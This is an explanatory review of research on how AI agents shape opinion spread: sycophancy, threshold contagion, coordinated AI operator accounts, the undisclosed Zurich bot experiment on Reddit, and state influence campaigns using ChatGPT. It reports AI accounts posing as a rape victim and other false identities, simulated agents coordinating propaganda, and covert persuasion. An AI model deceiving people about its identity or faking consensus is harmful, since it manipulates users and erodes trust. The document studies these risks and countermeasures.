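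Commercial pressure could still make chatbots more sycophantic, but there is little sign of this so far. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and they found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream and expert opinion. This would reduce polarisation, but if millions of people consult a few similar models, it could also homogenise their opinions, including on questions where the models make the same mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's decisions, so their results can't show whether participants also came to give the same reasons.

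### A mediator and a network of artificial users

In a group discussion, an AI agent can influence what the group agrees on as well as what each person thinks. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used a language model as a mediator. It read group members' written opinions and drafted a statement the whole group might endorse. According to *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, the AI was better than human mediators at helping people with different views find common ground, and its statements still included dissenting views.

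A mediator gives every member the same text, so it can't flatter people on opposite sides separately. But people can accept a joint statement without changing their minds. Two people can endorse a sentence that calls for "controlled but humane" immigration and still want very different numbers of immigrants. Studies of mediation should therefore measure private opinions as well as support for the statement.

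In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 people use an artificial social network whose other users were AI agents, and varied how polarised the discussion was. Participants found the polarised discussions more emotional than the less polarised ones. The polarised discussions also made group identity more prominent and reduced expressed uncertainty.

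The main advantage of this method over the feed experiments is that the researchers could control how everyone around the participant behaved. However, the reported effects concern how people experienced the discussion, and a discussion can seem hostile without changing anyone's position, so they are not evidence that the agents polarised people's opinions.

### People and agents on the same grid

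Léna Gaubert and colleagues went further in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* by putting people and agents in the same network. The network was a five-by-five grid, and each position held a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At the start, statements that red meat causes these diseases filled slightly more than half of the grid, and statements that it doesn't filled the rest.

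In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position:

1. The participant read the position's current statement and those of its neighbours above, below and to either side. This made five statements in the middle of the grid and three in a corner.
2. The participant chose the one that "this group would most likely agree with".
3. The participant then rewrote it to reflect what the group would probably accept. The new version replaced the old statement, and the participant left.

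The researchers ran the experiment with people, with agents based on Grok-4-Fast and with equal numbers of both. Participants did not know which statements came from agents. Another language model scored every statement as 1 (for the claim), −1 (against) or 0 (neutral or balanced), and the researchers calculated the polarisation index and the neighbour correlation index defined earlier:

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Final NCI |
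|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Agents only | 21 | 0.36 (average) | 0.33 (average) |
| Half people, half agents | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

A starting split of 14 statements to 11 gives a polarisation index of 0.99, so all three networks converged a great deal. The mixed network converged most, and its neighbouring statements were also the most alike. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that agents may bridge the two sides, for instance by writing statements that combine both views.

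But the low figure for the mixed network may not reflect a compromise, because statements against the claim disappeared from it over time. Once only positive and neutral statements remain, the index can't exceed 0.25. With 18 positive statements and 7 neutral ones, for example, it is 0.20, the value the researchers found. The human network kept the greatest variety of opinions. Whether the mixed network's result is an improvement depends partly on whether the opinions it lost were wrong, which the index doesn't measure.

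Chance is a bigger problem because the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. Only the agent networks give an estimate of how much results vary between runs. The 95% confidence interval for their average polarisation, 0.22 to 0.49, implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single runs. The human and mixed results differ by only 0.25, so if networks with people vary as much as networks of agents, a repeat could easily reverse their order. The differences in NCI are uncertain for the same reason.

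The procedure also differed between people and agents. The agents received an explanation of the experiment and could see the group's statements while rewriting, whereas people had to rely on memory. These differences could have helped the agents match their neighbours more closely, regardless of how they affected the people around them.

Nobody took part in the experiment twice, so it also tracked changes in the text at each position, not changes in any person's opinion. Participants predicted what others would accept instead of saying what they themselves believed. Someone convinced that red meat is harmless could have passed on a statement that it causes cancer because most of their neighbours said so. Although the question is disputed, few people treat their view on red meat as part of their political identity, so the result might not apply to abortion or gun control.

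To test the effect of this wording, Gaubert and colleagues did another 21 runs in which they asked agents to choose and rewrite statements according to their own opinion. Average final polarisation was 0.57, compared with 0.36 when agents had to predict what the group would accept. The difference of 0.21 is statistically significant and nearly as large as the gap between the human and mixed networks. The NCI hardly changed (0.38 against 0.33), so neighbouring statements were about as similar under either instruction. The change might have made the human network more polarised too, but the researchers did not ask people for their own opinions.

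## How AI agents change the spread of behaviour through human networks

The statements on the mixed grid of people and agents could combine parts of both views. Many other behaviours, such as installing an app or reposting a message, are all-or-nothing. Researchers usually model these choices by giving each person an adoption threshold, which is the number or share of their contacts who must adopt a behaviour before they do. If AI agents have lower thresholds than people, adding them to a network could spread a behaviour to people it would not otherwise reach.

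### How one threshold can stop a spread

Take six people in a row, A to F, each of whom knows the two nearest people on either side. A knows only B and C, for example, while D knows B, C, E and F. Everyone adopts a new app once two contacts use it, except D, who needs three. A and B start using the app:

1. C knows both A and B, and adopts.
2. D now has two contacts who use the app, B and C, but needs a third.
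3. E knows only one user, C, and F knows none. The spread stops at three people out of six.

If D's threshold drops from three to two, D adopts after C, E follows because C and D both use the app, and F follows D and E. All six people adopt the app, although only one of them became easier to convince. Lowering F's threshold to one instead would have changed nothing, because neither of F's contacts would have adopted.

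Sociologists use the term "complex contagion" for spread that needs reinforcement from several contacts. In a simple contagion, such as measles, one contact can be enough.

### Agents that need fewer adopters

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured AI agents' thresholds by repeating two experiments that people had already completed. One, with 277 people, was about energy policy, and the other, with 284, was about a messaging app. The results here come from the November 2026 version, which the journal *npj Complexity* accepted.

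In a choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between options while the researchers vary the features, including how many others have already adopted. The choices reveal how much each feature counts. In a simple version, the value of adopting is $a+bs$, where $s$ is the share of contacts who have adopted, $b$ is the weight on their choices, and $a$ is the appeal of the option when nobody else has it. Someone adopts when the value rises above zero, so the threshold is

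$$s^*=-\frac{a}{b}$$

With $a=-2$ and $b=5$, the threshold is 40%. Doubling $b$ to 10 lowers it to 20%, but so does halving the initial reluctance to $a=-1$, so a low threshold alone doesn't show whether an agent has a high $b$ or little initial reluctance. An agent with a high $b$ follows the crowd more and would probably do so with other products too, whereas one with little initial reluctance may just like this product.

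Across five language models, agents generally needed fewer adopters around them than people did before adopting a behaviour themselves. GPT-5 mini was an exception in the energy experiment but not in the messaging app experiment, so a model's threshold on one subject seems a poor guide to its threshold on another.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if some members of a community had the agents' thresholds. They ran 155,520 simulations on 18 friendship networks from American schools, recorded in the Add Health study of adolescents, and varied the share of agents. When agents made up 20% of a network, they multiplied the spread by 1.14 in one comparison and by 2.22 in another. The increase was largest with DeepSeek and smallest with Gemini.

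The six-person example suggests why the size of the increase can vary so much. Agents add little when a behaviour already reaches nearly everyone, but when it stalls halfway, a few low thresholds in the right places can double its reach. The multiplier therefore depends on the network and the behaviour as well as the agents, and it would be a mistake to apply a figure like 2.22 to another product.

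The study was a computer simulation that combined the choices of one group of people, the friendships of another, and agents' choices obtained from prompts. No agents entered a real community. The increase also depends on people responding to an agent's choice much as they would to a friend's, which they may not do if they know it is an agent. This is especially important for a messaging app, because people want the app their friends use so that they can message them, and they gain nothing from an agent having installed it.

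### Why 2 of 10 contacts differ from 20 of 100

A threshold expressed as a share assumes that only the share matters. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this assumption. Both had worked on the echo-chamber model described at the start. They showed an agent one of four political posts, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare it. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate the response function

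$$f(m,k)=P(\text{share}\mid m\text{ of }k\text{ contacts have shared})$$

An agent's chance of resharing a post depended on more than the proportion of its contacts who had shared it. Both $f(2,10)$ and $f(20,100)$ describe 20% of contacts, but an agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts reshared at most 1% of the time, whereas one with 20 among 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

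The number of sharers can't be the only thing that matters either. The table gives the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share, with the range across the four posts:

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Approximate number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The more contacts an agent has, the more of them must share a post before the agent does, though they make up a smaller proportion of its contacts. This might be sensible for an agent looking for popular posts, since 20 sharers are better evidence of popularity than two.

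The text of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent reshared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time, but reshared the two posts about migration and the one about defunding the police at most 23% of the time. Agents with two contacts almost always reshared the gun post when one of them had shared it. For agents with few contacts, the gun post was therefore a simple contagion, which spreads after a single exposure, while the other posts mostly needed more than one sharer.

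To get from single decisions to a whole cascade, we also need to count how often an agent decides. Baumann and Starnini's agents reconsidered each time another contact shared, so the probability that an agent has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-f(j,k)\big)$$

If an agent's probabilities of sharing at the first three exposures are 10%, 20% and 50%, then $F=1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. The agent is therefore likely to share by the third exposure, even though no single exposure gives it more than a 50% chance of sharing.

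The researchers ran cascades on three kinds of network with 1,000 agents each: a sparse random one, a denser random one, and one with a few hubs that have far more contacts than the rest. Predictions based on the measured $f(m,k)$ were close to the results, including for the proportion of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. This accuracy is less impressive because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The more useful finding is that the predictions fail badly without $k$.

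The actual cascades fell between two predictions based on agents measured only in a large group, where each had 155 contacts. One prediction assumes that agents respond to the proportion of their contacts who have shared a post, and the other that they respond to the number. Consider an agent with four contacts, one of whom has shared. If the proportion matters, 25% is far above what an agent in the large group needs, so the agent should share almost at once. Every post would then spread widely on every network, even when only 0.5% of agents shared it at the start. If the number matters, one sharer persuades almost nobody, and an agent with four contacts can never see more than four sharers. The posts would then hardly spread at all.

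Averaging the response over agents with different numbers of contacts is also unreliable. In the network with hubs, 71% of agents had three to five contacts, but a plain average over every number of contacts gave 94% of the weight to the 11% of agents with ten or more. Those agents needed a smaller share of their contacts to be sharing a post before they shared it too, so the average predicted that posts would take off from 1% of agents or fewer, when they actually needed between 4% and 13%. Baumann and Starnini tried two better averaging methods, which at best reduced the typical error from 14% of the population to 8%.

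The error has no simple correction because its direction depends on the post. On the sparse network, the plain average understated how readily agents with few contacts shared the gun post, so it missed a cascade that happened.

These results all come from one small model, Mistral 7B, with one prompt describing the agent as a social media user "that tries to maximize engagement". An agent with that instruction has a reason to share whatever looks popular. An agent with a political persona, or one that remembers declining the same post an hour ago, might respond quite differently. The evidence on people is mixed and gives little support for the same pattern. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the share of contacts people needed did not appear to depend on how many contacts they had, and studies of Twitter in which well-connected users were less likely to share any given message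 because more messages competed for their attention.

The finding also matters for the school simulations, because students differ in how many friends they have. A threshold that holds for an agent with ten contacts may be wrong for one with three, and the error would be largest in schools where a few students have far more friends than the rest.

### When clustered ties help

The six people in the row could reinforce one another because their contacts also knew each other. A network with many such overlaps is clustered. If we replaced their ties with random ones, the app would reach new people sooner, but each new person would be less likely to know two users.

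Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, describe this as a choice between reach and reinforcement. In their model, a person who meets an adopter adopts with a low probability $p_1$, which rises to $p_2$ once they have met enough different adopters. Suppose everyone has six contacts, reinforcement begins with the third adopter, and the first adopters are one person and two of that person's contacts. In a random network those two contacts usually don't know each other, and the three adopters together reach 14 others, each of whom usually meets only one of them. In a clustered network all three can know each other, in which case they reach only six others, but two of those six meet all three adopters.

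With $p_2=0.8$, the expected number of new adopters in the first round is:

| Chance of adopting without reinforcement ($p_1$) | Random network | Clustered network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Clustered networks spread a behaviour better than random ones only when people hardly ever adopt it without reinforcement. In full simulations, Wan and colleagues found that clustered networks spread a behaviour to at least 5% more of the population in at most 22% of the combinations they examined of ordinary and reinforced adoption probabilities ($p_1$ and $p_2$). The reinforced probability had to be nearly twice the ordinary one, a ratio rarely found in studies of real peer influence. Random networks usually did as well or better.

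In October 2026, Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite with AI agents, in conditions where clustering should help (*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*). The agents judged claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, which they couldn't know from training. Each agent read how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim, then answered "adopt" or "decline". The probability of adopting rose with the number of peers along an S-shaped curve, as in the conformity tests described earlier. To adopt a plausible claim, agents needed three peers to have accepted it if those peers were experts, but more than nine if they were unreliable.

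The researchers then put 30 agents on networks with the same average number of ties. The table shows the average share of agents that ended up believing the claim:

| Model and claim | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

These comparisons used claims near the tipping point, where the same claim sometimes spread to most of the population and sometimes died out. The averages therefore probably reflect how often a claim spread widely more than how far it typically spread. For very plausible or very implausible claims, the type of network would matter much less.

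The need for reinforcement also came partly from the prompt. Each agent's prompt included the statement that if enough trusted peers accept a claim, "you tend to accept it too", which is close to an instruction to have a threshold. The threshold disappeared with other personas. Credulous agents adopted a claim after a single peer did, and hardened agents never adopted it, whatever their peers believed. Clustering would be unlikely to help a claim spread among either group.

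Another problem is that the program converted each agent's neighbourhood to a scale of ten, so an agent with two believers among four neighbours read that five of its ten peers believed the claim. This assumes that only the share of believers matters, which Baumann and Starnini found to be false for a similar Mistral model. Every agent had the same number of neighbours in the most clustered network, but the number varied in the random one, so the conversion could have affected the two networks differently. The result has the same direction in all three comparisons and fits the theory, but I would not rely on the size of the gap.

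### One behaviour everywhere, or a different one in each group

Faster spread makes a network uniform only if the behaviour can get from one group into the next. Suppose each member of a group has six contacts inside the group and two outside, and everyone outside has adopted the behaviour but nobody inside has. Each member then sees 25% of their contacts adopting. If members adopt only when at least 40% of their contacts have, nobody in the group will adopt. The network stays split between adopters outside the group and non-adopters inside it, however fast the behaviour spread before reaching the group.

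If a fifth of the group's members, picked at random, are agents with a threshold of 25%, those agents adopt immediately. A person who knows at least two of them then has at least four contacts who have adopted, and adopts as well. About 34% of the people in the group would have two or more agents among their six inside contacts, and most of the others would soon follow. If the same agents were spread so evenly that nobody knew more than one, no person in the group would adopt. In general, a group does not adopt as long as each member's share of adopting contacts stays below that member's threshold, and low-threshold agents inside the group can raise that share above the threshold.

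That applies to a single behaviour with no rival. With two rivals, such as two messaging apps that start in different groups, low thresholds can have the opposite effect. Each group quickly adopts whichever app reaches it first, and what happens next depends on how easily its members switch. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents gave up a belief much less readily than they adopted it. In their study, they added agents that always believed a claim until the whole population accepted it, then removed that pressure, and the population went on believing. They did not test competing claims, but agents that adopt easily and rarely switch would tend to preserve whatever each group settled on first. If all the agents run on one model that strongly favours one option, that option may win in every group anyway.

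The naming game provides some evidence on rival behaviours, since two names compete from the start. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran it on networks of up to 100,000 simulated agents, using choice probabilities measured from four language models. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network. Compared with a fully mixed population, consensus took up to twelve times as long when each agent had four contacts, but at most 1.8 times as long for the same model with 16 contacts. In two cases, the network changed the winner. For example, GPT-4o's agents nearly always settled on "tall" over "short" when any agent could meet any other, but on "short" when each had four fixed contacts.

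People did less well than the simulated agents in a comparable experiment that Passaro and colleagues cite. They reached a common convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not on a ring-like network or on a random network with four contacts each. This may be due more to the length of the game than to a difference between people and agents, because the simulated agents could play for 100,000 rounds and no human group can. In the classical naming game on a grid, neighbours agree first, patches with different names form, and the patches merge only slowly. A researcher who stopped the game halfway would find local majorities that looked stable, even though the population was still moving towards a single name.

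The random networks in that study also lacked the separate communities that kept the behaviour out in the example above. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents would reach consensus across groups with little contact with each other.

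## Undisclosed and coordinated AI accounts

In most of the cases so far, the agents had no common plan. But someone who wants to push an opinion can run many AI accounts with the same goal and hide that they are connected or that they are AI. Simulations show how such accounts might affect other agents, and a few real cases give some idea of how people respond.

### Ten operators among fifty agents

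Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025; presented at The Web Conference 2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a campaign on a platform modelled on X. Ten of the 50 agents were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 had profiles derived from real Twitter users. Half of these sympathised with the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

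The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the first condition, operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also agreed on a shared plan every five rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
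| Similarity of the texts they posted | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing their teammates made operators coordinate almost as closely as planning together did. They write that operators received no coordination guidelines. But according to the paper's appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also included explicit instructions to coordinate, so the names alone may not explain the closer coordination.

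Operators still showed much of the coordination when they knew only the goal. Of their reposts, 82% were of other operators' posts, compared with about 18% if they had chosen posts at random. The secret hashtag may have helped them recognise one another. Ten copies of one model with the same assignment are also likely to write similar posts.

Over 80% of sympathetic agents picked up the hashtag after seeing no more than ten of the operators' posts, while opponents needed more exposure. Better coordination increased reposts, but comments per post stayed at about 0.33 and the audience became no more diverse. The researchers point out that using a hashtag does not imply agreement, and they did not measure opinions. The campaign made a candidate look popular, mostly with help from agents who already leaned towards that candidate. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda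 Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports consistent results from a later version with 500 agents.

### Pressure from one side or from both

Two later simulations did measure opinions. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 all read one another's opinions for ten rounds. Up to ten of them were biased agents that always held the most favourable position, +2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The others started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move one step per round. The table shows how far these neutral agents moved on average, depending on the number of biased agents:

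| Proposal | None | 2 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Strong climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 1.92 |

With six biased agents, 12% of the group, the neutral agents moved 0.7 to 1.2 points more than they did with none. Two biased agents did not reliably have this effect, since on climate the neutral agents moved less with two than with none. On three of the topics, the model already leaned towards the biased agents' side. The researchers did not test whether a minority could push the group against the model's leaning, which could be harder, as it was for some of the committed minorities in the naming game.

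Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language makes a group more open to minority influence than classical models predict. Their comparison was a Friedkin–Johnsen model in which neutral agents gave half the weight to their starting opinion, and these agents moved only 0.47 points with ten biased agents. But the result depends on that weight. Suppose each neutral agent instead adopts the average opinion of the 49 others, ten of whom are fixed at 2. If the neutral agents start at an average of 0, after ten rounds they are at

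$$2\left[1-\left(\tfrac{39}{49}\right)^{10}\right]\approx 1.80$$

The language-model agents moved less than this on AI safety and about this far on the other topics. They were more open to influence than stubborn agents, but no more open than agents that just average opinions.

The neutral agents' reasons also came to resemble those of the biased agents, even where their opinions had moved only moderately. Someone who read only the texts could therefore overestimate how much the agents agreed. But text similarity and opinion change have no common unit, so it is hard to tell which changed more. The biased agents also rewrote their reasons every round and may have moved towards the neutral agents' wording.

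In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) placed two, four or six manipulators on both sides of an issue. Each one took the most extreme version of the view it already held and posted as often as possible. The polarisation index was higher with manipulators than without them, and it rose as their number increased. Manipulators whose views were fixed had a much larger effect than those that could be persuaded. The index includes the manipulators themselves, so their own extreme views account for a small part of the increase.

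Spreading manipulators across communities was more effective than the researchers' other methods, including giving the role to the best-connected agents. Unlike those methods, it also alternated between communities on opposite sides, and the balance between sides may explain some of its advantage.

The researchers tried several countermeasures, including neutral posts, extra ties between random agents and a filter that blocked half of all extreme content. These measures reduced the damage, but generally did not return polarisation to its original level. Moderators that argued against the majority view around them worked better than neutral ones in a polarised network, but could increase polarisation when there were no manipulators.

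Making every agent more active had a notable effect, perhaps because the manipulators then wrote a smaller share of the posts. If six manipulators each post ten times as often as 94 ordinary agents, they write 39% of all posts. If the ordinary agents then post four times as often, the manipulators' share falls to 14%. A platform could get a similar result by limiting how often each account can post, although an operator could respond by opening more accounts. Unlike people, the agents could not unfollow the manipulators.

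A covert campaign can cause either homogenisation or polarisation, depending on what its operator wants. Biased agents on one side made a group's opinions more uniform, while manipulators on both sides polarised them.

### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI accounts on people in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The researchers had a model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and used these guesses to tailor some replies.

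According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. This figure is weak evidence. The researchers never published the study, and the University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that they did not control for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or how the forum's reward system works. The forum's users have also asked for counterarguments, and a delta, awarded for changing someone's mind, doesn't show that the change lasted.

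*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43% of these comments the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, and 75% appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws. People on the forum seem to rely on such appeals much less, though that comparison comes from other studies, not the same discussions. The analysis can't show whether the false identities made the comments more persuasive.

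The AI accounts in the Reddit experiment posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). These identities were one reason people condemned the experiment. Nobody in the forum had consented, and its rules ban undisclosed AI content. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had harmed the forum, because people might no longer trust that they were talking to other people.

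The researchers replied that people who know about an experiment behave differently, and that real manipulators would not ask for consent. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. A research ethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compared the forum to a school, where researchers would ask the administration first. The moderators said they would have refused. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team stopped using the data.

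### Campaigns from Russia and Iran

In October 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert political campaigns, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One came from Russia and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a supposed research centre through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for and wrote much of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), however, they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

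The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to attract little attention. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories in established media generally reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Some claims of success come from reports by the operators themselves, who had a reason to impress their superiors.

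In both campaigns, people used older methods with support from AI. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, this combination is likely to remain more common than fully autonomous campaigns because effective operations depend on local networks of people.

### Can many accounts fake a consensus?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns about a more autonomous kind of campaign. It defines a swarm as a set of AI accounts that have lasting identities, work towards a common goal, vary their style and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision.

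Their most persuasive argument is that a swarm can persuade people without good arguments or false facts, because people treat the number of others who hold an opinion as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a mayor took a bribe, and considers a person 1.5 times as likely to make this accusation if it is true. If ten independent people make it, the odds rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}\approx58$, and the probability rises to 94%. If one operator wrote all ten posts, they count as at most one accusation, and the probability should rise to no more than 27%. A reader who still arrives at 94% is mistaken only about how many people are speaking. Fake accounts could also pose as the adopters that people need to see before they adopt an opinion themselves.

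A swarm of AI accounts could make a whole society appear to agree. It could also make a different opinion falsely appear to be the majority view in each community, which would push the communities apart.

The main counterargument is that posts can only influence people who see them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that in Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that AI removes the cost and delay of running such accounts by hand. But making posts cheaper does not get them more readers, as the Iranian comments show. Most posts in another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, also got few views, according to Kurs' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign*.

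Even people who see AI messages may hardly react to them. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from apparent bots and apparent people. The awards did not make users more active, though they encouraged users to communicate directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against participants' views on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Over eight weeks this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. However, that experiment used a single hidden persuader, so it did not test the effect of an apparent majority.

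A campaign's size relative to its community also matters. The ten biased agents in the simulation by Berjawi and colleagues made up a fifth of the group, and everyone read them. The Zurich accounts wrote 10 to 15 of about 7,000 daily posts on r/changemyview. To write a fifth of the posts there, a campaign would have to add about 1,750 a day, while in a forum with 50 posts a day it would need 13. A swarm is therefore much more likely to fake a consensus in a small community than to change the opinion of a country. The evidence for this is incomplete, because researchers can only study the campaigns that someone has discovered.

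### Labels, proof of humanity and detection

Labelling AI accounts would do little to make a good argument less persuasive, since people in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues found a chatbot about as convincing whether or not they knew it was an AI. Labels should help more against a fake consensus, because readers could ignore the labelled accounts when judging how many people hold a view. But covert operators will not label their own accounts, so platforms would have to detect those accounts first. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm, and warn that swarms could use false reports to get their opponents labelled.

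Platforms could instead require proof that each account belongs to a human. This would make running thousands of fake accounts more expensive, especially if each person could verify only one. Schroeder and colleagues consider it promising but note that millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and operators can take over verified accounts. Dissidents may need anonymity, so the researchers favour systems that verify a person without revealing a name. Such proof would not have exposed the Russian research centre's employees, who were real people acting in good faith.

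A third option is to look for accounts that behave alike. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, operators overlapped in what they reposted about three times as much as ordinary agents did, even when they did not know who their teammates were. The simulated operators did not try to avoid detection, though real ones would. In the Zurich test, shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from other users, caught 21 of the 34 accounts in two weeks. The moderators learned about the rest only when the researchers told them.

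Genuine movements also post similar messages at the same time, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to covert campaigns, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of all other accounts. The share of flagged accounts that really belong to a campaign is then

$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.02}\approx31\%$$

More than two thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent. A platform could more safely use such a detector to choose which groups of accounts to investigate than to ban accounts automatically. Platforms also have a reason to ignore bots, because removing them lowers user numbers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend outside audits and access to data for independent researchers.

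AI companies can sometimes spot a campaign from how its operators use their models, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models for different tasks, so one company may see only part of a campaign. When a campaign places articles under invented names, as the Iranian one did, checks on social media accounts come too late, and editors would have to verify who their contributors are.
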